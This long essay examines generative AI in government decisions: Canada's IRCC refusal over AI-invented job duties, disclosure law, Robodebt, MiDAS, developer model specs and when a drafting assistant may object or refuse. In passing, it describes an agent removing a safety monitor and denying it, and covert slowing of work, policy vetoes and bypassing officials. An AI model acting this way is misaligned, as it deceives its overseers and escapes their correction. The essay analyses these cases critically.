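Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence. IRCC refused her in February 2026 because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. It listed those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". Powell (2026) reports in *When AI gets it wrong* that she had never done this work or described it in her application.

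The letter ended with a disclaimer acknowledging that IRCC had used generative AI. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which summarises the Toronto Star's original report, the disclaimer stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended a decision. The letter is believed to be the first refusal in which IRCC explicitly mentioned generative AI.

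Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how a human had made this decision, and said he "would love to see what the officer saw". Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports the department's reply that a human officer had decided and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making. The department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider. Powell's April column does not say whether Adé then got her permanent residence.

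Vukelic thinks the AI made up the duties, and he may well be right. But an officer could also have pasted a paragraph from an electrician's file, or the AI could have accurately summarised a misfiled document. The disclaimer doesn't help anyone outside the department tell which of these happened.

Most readers would take "verified" in the disclaimer to mean that somebody had compared the duties with the application, and anyone who did so would have noticed the robot panels. The disclaimer may still have been true in a narrow sense, if an officer looked over the text and ticked a box. A more specific sentence, such as "An officer compared this summary with your employer's letter on 12 February", would have been harder to write without making the comparison.

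Adé discovered the mistake because the letter listed the duties. If it had said only that her experience did not qualify, she would not have learned from the disclaimer what had gone wrong.

### Whether a summary is part of the decision

The claim by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) that AI played no role depends on what counts as part of the decision. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister, states that the department does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". The same note lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI and mentions a new internal chatbot that helps staff with writing, summarising and analysis. IRCC's strategy puts creating summaries and producing documents among "everyday" uses, which it considers low-risk and outside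 the decision-making process.

These statements are consistent only if summarising an applicant's file does not support the decision about it. The Government of Canada's own guide implies that it does, because a summary that an officer sees while deciding counts as partial automation. The guide is more convincing here, since Adé's refusal depended on whether her duties matched. If a model supplied the description of those duties, it supplied the deciding fact.

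The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo has complained about this kind of classification for years. Bellissimo (2026) writes that because an officer makes the final decision, the department treats its tools as operational supports that need less transparency. An agency can avoid the problem by describing what the tool did instead of whether it "decided". For example, "A generative AI tool summarised your employment documents" is useful to an applicant whether or not the tool's work counts as deciding.

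### What each reader needs

Agencies often discuss disclosure as if there were one notice to write. But the people who might want to know about a model's part need quite different things:

| Reader | What they need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding official | Which passages and facts the model added, what it read, and what it could not read | Check the doubtful parts before signing |
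| Agency staff who investigate errors | The model and version, its instructions, the documents it received, its draft, and the official's changes | Trace a mistake and find other cases with the same one |
| Affected person | What the tool did in their case, which facts counted against them, and how to ask a person to look again | Correct the facts or appeal |
| Reviewing court | The reasons and the record, plus the internal log if there is a specific cause for doubt | Judge whether the official considered the case |

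The official needs the most detail before signing. The assistant could display its wording in a different colour. The colours become unreliable once the official starts editing, since a sentence may soon mix the model's words with the official's. The software should also save the model's first draft and the signed version, so that anyone can compare them later.

For the internal record, the software should save both what the model received and what it wrote. In Adé's case, the department could then probably have found out within minutes whether the electrical work came from the model, another applicant's documents or the officer. If the tool had mixed up two files, the department would also have known to look for an electrician whose application described research on ageing. These logs take up little storage, but they contain personal information and need the same protection as the rest of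 the file.

Timing records can also be revealing, but they are easy to overinterpret. Daily Hive quotes Bellissimo on a case in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had really reviewed the application. A matching timestamp is a good reason to investigate, but software can also give several steps the same timestamp when it saves them together.

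The affected person needs much less detail about the model. A worker who has lost a benefit claim will get little from a model's version number, and twenty pages of prompts would make the reasons harder to find. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has taken a useful step by sending officers' decision notes with refusal letters, though it may remove portions of the notes (*Explaining application refusals*, 2025). The notes help most if the officer wrote them, because if a model wrote both the letter and the notes, the applicant only gets a second generated text.

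A court can often review a decision without knowing what the software did. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reported that a Canadian judge had found that a citation to a nonexistent case undermined a decision. That defect is the same whether a person or the software invented the case. The internal log matters more when the reasons read well but something suggests that the official never considered them. A finding that matches nothing in the file, like the one about Adé's duties, should be enough for a court to ask for the log. Agencies therefore have to keep the logs at least until the time for appeals and judicial review has passed.

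### Notice and explanation duties

Canada has some of the most detailed rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by how seriously their decisions could affect people. Under the 2023 text, which the government has since amended, a department using a system above the lowest level must announce in plain language that the system will make all or part of the decision. If the decision is a denial, the department must also give the person a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached that decision. For a system at the lowest level, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results.

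The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that the explanation describe the system's role, the training and client data, how the system processed the data, and what it produced. Adé would have learned from such an explanation what the AI had contributed to her refusal.

Before using such a system, a department also has to complete a risk questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and publish the results. Some of its 106 questions are about audit trails, the reasons the system produces and ways to challenge a decision. But a department that regards its chatbot as ordinary office software may never fill in the questionnaire.

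Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an agency that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Article 86 entitles anyone seriously affected by such a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For benefits and asylum tools, the notice duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the oversight duties. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably do little for claimants before then. Even after that date, an agency that successfully classifies its tool as "preparatory" has no duty under Article 26 to tell anyone about it.

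The UK relies more on publishing information about each tool. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. These records help journalists and researchers, but they describe the tool in general and do not show whether an official used it on a particular person's file, so an asylum claimant may never learn that a model summarised their interview.

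American federal rules have moved away from individual notice. In 2024 OMB told agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. The rules that replaced this guidance in April 2025 dropped the requirement but kept the right to human review and appeal where appropriate. That right is harder to use if nobody tells you that AI was involved. Some states have gone further. Since 2025, California state agencies have had to include a disclaimer and a way to reach a human when they use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits. It is less clear whether this covers a letter that a model drafts and an official edits and signs.

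### Reasons to tell the affected person

Disclosure helps people contest a decision, particularly when the model has left something out. Adé could see the invented duties, but a worker whose email is missing from a summary sees only a letter stating that they never objected. They might assume the official read the email and rejected it. If the letter adds that an AI tool summarised their documents, they have a reason to send the email again and ask the official to read it.

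Notices can also expose problems that the agency has missed. A single strange refusal looks like one official's mistake, but if lawyers see similar mistakes in ten letters that all mention the same tool, they can tell the agency that the tool may be at fault. An agency with good internal logs could find the pattern itself if someone reviewed them.

Honesty is another argument for disclosure. It is weaker than it first seems when the model supplied only the wording, because few people imagine that officials personally compose every sentence of a standard letter. It is much stronger when the letter describes what the official did. A claimant who reads "I have reviewed your medical evidence" may decide not to appeal because of it. If the official has read only a model's summary, the letter has misled the claimant about something that matters to them, even if the denial is right.

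### The cost in trust

The main experimental evidence against disclosure comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Across 13 experiments, participants trusted professors, analysts, investment funds and others less when they disclosed using AI than when they did not. The effect persisted when disclosure was mandatory and under every wording tested. It was weaker among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but did not disappear. However, trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

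That last result matters for agencies because their use of AI often becomes public through lawsuits, journalists or freedom of information requests. An agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI may avoid losing a little trust with each letter, but lose much more when the use is discovered. However, none of the experiments involved a benefit denial. A claimant who distrusts an agency cannot go to a competitor, and is more likely to appeal or to give up on a system that seems unresponsive.

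Suppose an agency sends 10,000 denials a year, some of them incorrect, and a notice disclosing the model's part leads an extra 2% of recipients to appeal, adding 200 appeals. If 10 of them succeed, the notice has helped 10 people, but the 190 unsuccessful appeals delay everyone else's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 10 people would have lost. These numbers are invented, but an agency could measure the real ones by including the notice in a random half of its letters.

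Lower trust is a problem only if the decisions deserved more. Chen and colleagues found that even a token review made people feel better about an algorithm, which suggests that an agency could reassure most recipients by adding "an officer verified this" to every letter. Because the sentence would benefit the agency even when the review was token, a recipient who believed it might trust a decision that no one had properly checked.

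### Other objections

Disclosure can also shift blame. If a letter mentions AI, an official who failed to check it has an obvious excuse, and the agency can call a wrongful denial a technical fault. That would defeat much of the purpose of having an official decide. The notice should therefore name the person responsible for the decision next to the description of what the tool did. In Adé's case, by contrast, the department insisted on the officer's responsibility but did not explain how the officer had come to rely on those duties.

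Agencies also want to protect their internal deliberations. American courts generally keep drafts and staff advice out of the record they review, partly because employees would be less candid if the other side could read what they wrote. A model's draft needs less protection on this ground, since disclosure would not embarrass the model. The official's prompts need more. If officials fear that "I'm not sure this evidence is enough" will appear in court, they will stop typing such things, and the assistant will lose its best opportunity to help. It seems reasonable to keep prompts confidential in ordinary cases but preserve them in case a court needs them.

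Officials may also object to the number of notices. If every letter a model helped with carries a notice, nearly all letters soon will, and people will skip the notices just as officials skip general warnings. CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) reports that the Canadian Bar Association made a similar point to a federal consultation and recommended a proportionate, risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI.

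A sensible threshold for disclosure is whether the model supplied content that could affect the outcome. Summarising evidence, proposing an outcome and writing reasons would all count, but correcting the official's spelling would not. Translation should count, because a mistranslated sentence can misstate the facts. People would have more reason to read a notice that appeared only in these cases and described what the model did.

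### Caputo's dossier

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use in administrative action. It would record the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which versions the agency has used. This would extend the administrative record to cover the AI system, so a court reviewing a decision could examine the system as well as the case file.

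Two further proposals build on the dossier. One, a "material-model-change trigger", specifies when updating a system amounts to changing the rule it applies, so that the agency must follow a formal process first. Suppose a new model treats silence about a pay cut as acceptance, and the old one did not. Workers would then face a stricter rule even though nobody had amended the regulations. It is difficult to decide which updates matter, and if the trigger is too sensitive, agencies may keep an outdated model to avoid the paperwork.

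The other proposal is "deference to audit", under which courts would give weight to an agency's decisions if it had properly audited its AI tools, instead of deferring to its expertise. Caputo expects this to reduce the procedural burden, because one evaluation can support many decisions. That is an advantage over examining every file from scratch, but an audit measures how a tool usually performs. A summary tool that is right 99% of the time could still have wrongly stated that Adé had an electrician's job. A court that deferred to the audit might miss the error, so individual decisions need their own records.

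### The ten questions of "Record Sufficiency"

Brandes sets out what a record of one decision should contain. It should be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to use it in four ways: to explain the decision, to see its limits, to work through it again, and to challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. For a denial in the Colorado pay-cut case, the answers might look like this:

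| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The worker claimed benefits after quitting over a pay cut. |
| Why was the claim not already settled? | The worker and the employer disagreed about whether the worker had objected. |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Both statements and the pay records |
| Who or what decided? | The named official |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The worker had to object to the cut, and the official found that they had not. |
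| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | Benefits denied for this claim |
| What does the result not establish? | That the worker was dishonest, or that the cut was reasonable |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No evidence of an objection comes to light. |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | They can recheck the dates and pay, but not the official's impression of the witnesses. |
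| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | An appeal on the facts, by the date in the letter |

The question about what a result does not establish is unusual, and it is useful because another agency might otherwise read the denial as a finding that the worker had lied. Most of the answers are also short enough for an official to give easily.

Brandes developed the questions for a wider range of decisions, such as whether to accept a label in a dataset, and does not claim that a record answering them would satisfy any law. None of the questions is directly about which parts a model wrote. Brandes's format has a separate section on how the record itself was produced, where an agency could name the model and include its instructions and the official's changes.

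Automatic checks can help in a limited way. The basic check in Brandes's format accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks can reject blanks and flag a record made more than 24 hours after the decision, which would catch some reasons that officials write up later. But the statement "An officer verified all generated content" would pass all of these checks even if it were false.

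To test whether a record is true, someone needs evidence from outside it, such as the cited documents or a second record that the decision-maker does not control. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. A log that the drafting software creates automatically and the official cannot edit could serve as the second record. It might show that the officer never opened the applicant's employment letter, though it could not show that an officer who opened the letter had read it.

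### What the model can do itself

A drafting assistant does not control what the agency sends or keeps. It can, however, make an honest disclosure the easiest one to write.

The assistant should mark the passages and facts it has added, and put an accurate notice below the draft for the official to use, change or delete. The notice should describe the specific case, for example: "A generative AI tool summarised your employment documents and drafted this letter. [Name] made the decision. If the duties listed above are wrong, you can send a correction to this address." The assistant should not hide a notice in the letter or keep restoring one that the official has removed. If the agency's rules require a notice, the assistant can point this out once.

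The software should record the model's name and version. An automatic log is more reliable than the model's description of itself, which may give the wrong version or an incomplete account of its instructions.

Most importantly, the assistant should never write that an official has reviewed the information unless someone has told it so. A stock phrase such as "an officer has verified this information" is usually false at the time of drafting, because the review hasn't happened yet. The assistant can instead leave a visible gap, such as "[Officer: which documents did you compare with this summary?]", and write the sentence from the answer. If the official replies "the employer's letter, but not the tax records", the assistant should claim only that much.

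If the agency's template already contains the assurance, the assistant should point out that it is still unconfirmed and ask a specific question. In Adé's case, it could have asked where her application mentioned robot panels.

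## When an assistant should object or decline

Most officials want their letters to be right, so a question or a visible gap in the draft is usually enough to get a problem fixed. But sometimes an official reads the question and wants the letter anyway. The assistant then needs stronger ways to object. These need limits, because the assistant often sees only one file and has no legal power to decide anything.

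### A ladder of responses

The assistant can respond to a doubtful request in five ways. The table runs from the mildest to the strongest, using the Colorado pay-cut case:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A fact or ground is missing, and the official may know it. | "Did the worker object to the cut?" |
| Flag | The draft conflicts with the file or the law. | "The draft says the worker accepted the cut, but the email of 3 May protests about it." |
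| Record a concern | The official has seen a serious flag and goes ahead without resolving it. | A dated note in the file with the flag and the official's answer |
| Decline one passage | A sentence would be false or has no support. | The assistant writes the letter but leaves out "You never objected." |
| Decline the task | The whole document would deceive someone or do something plainly unlawful. | The assistant writes no denial and explains why. |

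The assistant should normally use the mildest response that could solve the problem. A mistaken refusal can delay someone's decision by a day and encourages the official to paste the file into a less cautious chatbot, whereas an unnecessary question takes the official only a few seconds to answer.

When an assistant disagrees with an official, it should usually flag its concern and then draft the decision as instructed. For example, if a worker and an employer give conflicting accounts and the official believes the employer, the assistant should write that finding even if the worker's account seems more convincing to it, because the official has the legal responsibility to choose between them.

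Recording a concern in a note is the response most open to abuse. The official should be able to see the note and reply to it, and the agency should tell staff in advance who else can read it. The assistant should write notes only about problems that could change the outcome. If it wrote one after every disagreement, officials would treat it as an informer and stop telling it anything useful.

### Vetoes, slow work and going around the official

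All five responses are open and leave the decision with the official. Three other kinds of resistance fail at least one of those conditions.

The first is a veto over policy. An assistant that refuses to write any benefit sanction because it considers sanctions cruel substitutes its own view for the legislature's. A simple test is whether the assistant would still make the same objection if the law changed. If Colorado abolished the rule about objecting to pay cuts, an assistant with a legal objection to the denial would drop it or find a new one, while an assistant with a policy objection would keep making it.

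Covertly slowing or weakening the work is worse than openly refusing it, because nobody can correct an objection they don't know about. An assistant might draft a deliberately weak denial, or take an hour over a file that needs a minute, to make the official give up. Managers would see only a tool that works badly, and might replace it without learning that it had objected.

Going around the official means contacting the claimant, a journalist or an ombudsman without permission. There is a serious argument for it, since people inside agencies have sometimes ignored warnings for years while the public suffered. But an assistant rarely knows what happened outside the file. A statement that looks groundless may rest on a phone call the official has not written up yet. A widely used model that reported every such case would send huge numbers of confidential records to outsiders, mostly for no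 benefit.

Two older automated systems show how much a single file can reveal, and also what it can't.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme now known as Robodebt looked for overpayments by comparing the income people reported with annual figures from the tax office. If it had no fortnightly figures, it divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

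Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat the student as having hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would then have to find old payslips to disprove it.

An average shows what somebody earned in a particular fortnight only if their pay never varied, and the legislation required the actual figure. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that spreading income over a year might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention this.

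More warnings followed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled these debts, told senior managers about the errors she was seeing. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings or stop averaging, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the practice had no proper legal basis, and the department left it as a draft.

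The government finally conceded the point in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought over her own debt. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), and put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of this, which it agreed to refund, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's evidence about who had known what helped reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

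An assistant writing the debt letters could have noticed most of the problem from the student's file alone. The draft letter states that the student earned $500 in the fortnight ending 14 March, but the file contains a benefit report of zero and an annual total from the tax office, and neither supports that statement. An assistant that links every finding to its source would have found no source for this one. Given the legislation, a current model would probably also have pointed out that the rule requires fortnightly income.

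However, the assistant could not have known how often the averages were wrong, that a tribunal member kept rejecting them, or that the department's lawyers had doubts. Its instructions would almost certainly have described averaging as approved policy. On that evidence, it could hardly have justified refusing to write any debt letters.

Declining to write one sentence would have been easy to justify. The assistant could have offered a true one instead: "Your employer reported $13,000 for the year. We do not know when you earned it." No official could sensibly demand money on that basis without first asking for payslips.

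Declining to write the same sentence in 433,000 letters might well have halted the scheme, and could be called a veto. But the government could still have collected payslips and recovered the real debts, or asked Parliament to change the law. If Parliament had passed a law saying that annual income counts as if people earned it evenly, the assistant should have written "the law treats you as having earned $500" without complaint, however unfair that seems.

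### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when they did not match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud with no person involved. Michigan then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

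In some cases, MiDAS also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to be concealing income from March.

The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. By the time it finished in 2017, it had reviewed 40,195 automated findings, of which 85% were wrong, and 22,589 findings in which staff had some part, of which 44% were wrong. A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean that the agency had paid the right amount, since a claimant can make an honest mistake. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but staff involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable.

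In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing, among other things, to complete its review. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later, about nine years after the system went live.

A finding of fraud requires that the claimant knew a figure was wrong. A typical MiDAS file contained a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire. An assistant asked to write "you intentionally misled the agency" should have noticed that the file contained nothing about intent. It could have asked whether the claimant had opened the questionnaire. It could also have written an accurate letter about a possible overpayment without using the word "fraud".

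Only someone with access to the whole caseload could have seen that fraud findings had risen sharply after the launch, or that large numbers of questionnaires were unopened. These patterns would have shown that the system was at fault, even though each file on its own suggested that the claimant had been careless.

An agency could connect the two views by counting flags. If an assistant attached the flag "no evidence of fortnightly earnings" to 20,000 debt letters in a month, nobody could treat it as one caseworker's problem. The assistant need not bypass anyone, provided the agency sets up the count openly and staff know about it. The count should go to someone outside the unit that runs the programme, such as an internal auditor. Robodebt's managers already had plenty of warnings, and giving them another dashboard might have changed very little.

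### The rules AI developers have written

Developers publish two kinds of rules relevant to this work: those that bind the customer, here the agency or its contractor, and those that describe how the model should behave.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including essential government services and migration, without human review. Customers who break the policies can lose access. A system like MiDAS would break this rule if it ran on an OpenAI model. The previous year's policies used the word "decisions", while the current ones cover "actions" and list submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to services. This change makes it harder for an agency to argue that its software only entered a fraud code and made no decision.

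The policies do not define "human review", so an official who approves drafts without scrutiny might satisfy them. OpenAI sets a similarly loose rule for users of its ChatGPT agent, who may not make automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement".

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* sets a stricter standard by requiring that human judgement over critical decisions be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". The company acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the capacity to assess its output, and promises to consider whether the design allows real judgement. It will not support automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for arrest, detention or denial of essential services. It also rules out using AI to evade legal limits or oversight.

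These principles set out which government work OpenAI will support, and its usage policies now apply them to customers in national security and law enforcement. A benefits office is in neither field, so it gets the looser rule. This is rather odd, because a wrongful benefit denial involves the same weaknesses in human review that the principles describe. OpenAI could apply the stricter standard to all binding decisions.

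Customer rules are also limited because a developer can see that an agency generated 10,000 denial letters, but usually can't tell whether anyone read them before they went out.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the main document about the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes it from the usage policies, which cover how people should use the products. The Spec contains a few hard rules that customers and users cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. When instructions conflict, the model follows a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI above the developer of an application and the developer above the user.

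In a drafting tool, the agency or its contractor is usually the developer and the official is the user. So the agency can instruct the assistant to ask for grounds before it writes a denial, and the official can't switch that off. Unfortunately, the agency can also tell the assistant to stop raising doubts. In this scheme, even truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that explicit instructions can override, though the hard rules still apply.

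An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) compared the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. It barred the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It also warned against asking people to confirm trivial steps, since they might get used to confirming everything. That is a good reason for an assistant to keep its milder objections brief.

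OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following professional norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which matters in benefits work because the person with most to lose is not the user. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, so it should not guess that an official wants a denial and argue for one.

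Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under the passages he quotes, the model should raise considerations that a person may have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. By his account, the model should also flag its disagreements, and may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. These rules fit the ladder fairly well. An assistant may tell an official that the worker's email looks decisive, but it may not approve the claim on the prediction that the official would eventually agree.

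However, publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. She adds that a week earlier the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agency should therefore test its own tool with a few improper requests before relying on it to object.

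Microsoft also has separate rules for customers and models. Its code of conduct for customers who build on its AI services covers applications that make decisions with varying levels of human intervention. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft about the company's own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document, centred on human control, that should guide development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A drafting assistant would therefore hand back a letter with a gap in it. The draft does not bind agencies, and Microsoft was not yet using it in training at the time of publication.

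Anthropic uses its equivalent document to train its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the text directly shapes the model's behaviour but that outputs might not always live up to it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little outside guidance on how to write such documents. An agency that cares about a specific rule, such as never describing an overpayment as fraud without evidence of intent, should put it in its own instructions and its contract.

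### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue for a stronger duty in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They say that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design AI agents to refuse to take illegal actions, even when the people they serve order them to. These agents would be loyal only within the law, unlike the "AI henchmen" the paper warns about, which do whatever their principals want and break the law when that is useful.

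The argument for a duty to refuse unlawful instructions is strongest for governments. Officials who wanted to break the law on a large scale have usually needed many other people to carry it out, and some of those people refuse, resign or tell someone. If obedient software does their work, the law loses this protection, which statutes didn't have to spell out because it came from the need for staff. A duty for AI assistants to refuse would restore some of it.

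Staff and lawyers objected to Robodebt, but the scheme still ran for four years, partly because it was automated and could run with so few of them cooperating. An assistant that declined to state unsupported income figures would have been harder to ignore than a worried caseworker.

O'Keefe and his co-authors are mainly concerned with fundamental law, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. Most bad benefit decisions don't violate laws of that kind. An official who misjudges whether a pay cut was reasonable has committed no crime, only an ordinary legal error that an appeal can fix. Their argument therefore supports declining to forge evidence or to punish a claimant for complaining, but it gives much less support to declining every draft the assistant considers legally doubtful.

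There is also a good objection to giving a model even this much power. Models misread the law, and they do worst when facts are missing. GPT-5 had a perfect record in Posner and Saran's test, where the facts were settled, but the models that Afane and colleagues tested usually overlooked missing facts. A confident refusal based on a misread file could leave a family without a decision for weeks. This objection weakens as models improve, and it applies less to refusals that need little legal skill, such as declining to invent a medical report.

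A second problem is that the staff who train a model answer to a company, while officials answer to ministers and legislators, who answer to voters. At the next election, voters can remove a government that adopted a harsh but lawful benefits policy, but not a training team in San Francisco that dislikes the policy. OpenAI accepts much of this, and notes in its national security principles that it is neither elected nor an oversight body. But a company also makes a choice when it trains a model to obey every instruction. The least intrusive choice is probably to hold officials to the laws their legislature passed, and leave disputed readings of those laws to the courts.

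A mistaken objection can also do more damage when it comes from an assistant. A caseworker who wrongly believes that a rule is unlawful holds up a few dozen files before a supervisor steps in. If 30 agencies use the same model and it makes the same mistake, work stops at all 30 at once, perhaps right after an update. A model that is too compliant also repeats its mistakes everywhere, and those are harder to notice because officials don't complain when it drafts a letter too readily.

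These objections support letting an assistant raise questions freely but refuse only in clear cases. It should decline if the law is clear and the file shows the violation. If a competent government lawyer could defend the draft, the assistant should flag the problem and then write what the official decides. An agency also needs a way to overrule a mistaken refusal quickly, and the simplest way is to ensure the official can always write the letter without the assistant.

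### What a civil servant would do

Career officials faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. The UK's *Civil Service Code* requires civil servants to give ministers evidence-based advice, even when ministers would rather not hear it. Once a minister has decided, civil servants must not frustrate the policy by declining to act on it. Australian legislation also calls for advice that is "frank, honest, timely and based on the best available evidence". Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong partly because officials did not give that advice, or gave it and then dropped it.

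Civil servants' duty to carry out policy covers only lawful policy, because the code also requires them to comply with the law. If an instruction conflicts with the code, they can raise it first with their managers and then with the independent Civil Service Commission.

British practice has a formal way to record a concern. The most senior official in a department is personally responsible to Parliament for how it spends money. If this official thinks a minister's spending proposal is poor value, they can ask the minister for a written direction. Once the minister gives it, the department carries it out, the public auditor receives a copy, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision. A drafting assistant's note could work similarly, with the official writing one line before the letter goes out, such as "I have read the email of 3 May and do not consider it an objection".

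The comparison with civil servants has limits. A civil servant who refuses an instruction may damage their career, and under the code, one who can neither resolve the matter nor carry out the instruction has to resign. This risk makes a civil servant's refusal rare and worth listening to. A model faces no such risk, so people have to judge its refusal by the reasons it gives. The civil servant also knows the office and remembers recent cases. An assistant that sees only one file should generally ask questions sooner than a civil servant would and be more reluctant to refuse.

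An assistant whose objection is overruled should keep working as well as a civil servant would in the same position. If the official has considered the assistant's concern and lawfully decided to deny the claim, the assistant should draft a denial letter as clear and accurate as an approval would have been.

### Four difficult requests

A claimant files an appeal one day late because a bus broke down. The law sets a 30-day limit with no exceptions, and the official asks for a letter rejecting the appeal. The result is harsh, but the official has given a real ground for it. The assistant should check the dates, confirm that the law has no exception, and write the letter, because further objection would only make the claimant wait longer for the same answer. It shouldn't ask whether the official feels comfortable with the outcome or add a sentence regretting the rule. If the claimant can still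 make a fresh claim, the letter should explain how.

In the next case, an official types "deny, insufficient evidence" for a disability claim. The file holds three consistent medical reports that support the claim and nothing against it. The assistant should ask why the evidence is insufficient. The official may have spoken to a doctor who withdrew one of the reports, in which case the file needs a note of the call and the claimant may be entitled to respond. Or the law may require a specialist's report, and all three came from a family doctor. When the claimant has to prove the case, a lack of evidence is often a good reason to deny it, and the assistant should not treat it as if the official had given no reason.

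If the official replies "just write something", the assistant should decline to invent a ground for the denial. The letter would have almost no content without one, so declining to write that passage means declining to write the letter. The assistant can still offer to draft an approval or a request for whatever report is missing.

Concealed motives are harder to judge. Suppose a café owner who has criticised the council in the local paper applies for an outdoor seating permit. The official types, "He's been nothing but trouble since that article. Refuse it on parking." The site is two parking spaces short, though the council often overlooks such shortfalls. The refusal letter could be entirely true and still hide why the council refused. The stated reason would be contrived, as in the US census case, and many legal systems treat punishing a critic as an improper use of power.

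The assistant should decline this task and explain why in a sentence. It can suggest passing the application to a colleague who was not involved in the dispute, and it can list how the council treated other sites with the same shortage, if it has those files. It should not contact the café owner or the newspaper. It also should not treat every irritable remark as an admission of an improper motive. If the official had written only "this man is exhausting, and he's two spaces short", the assistant should ask whether the council normally refuses applications because of such a shortage.

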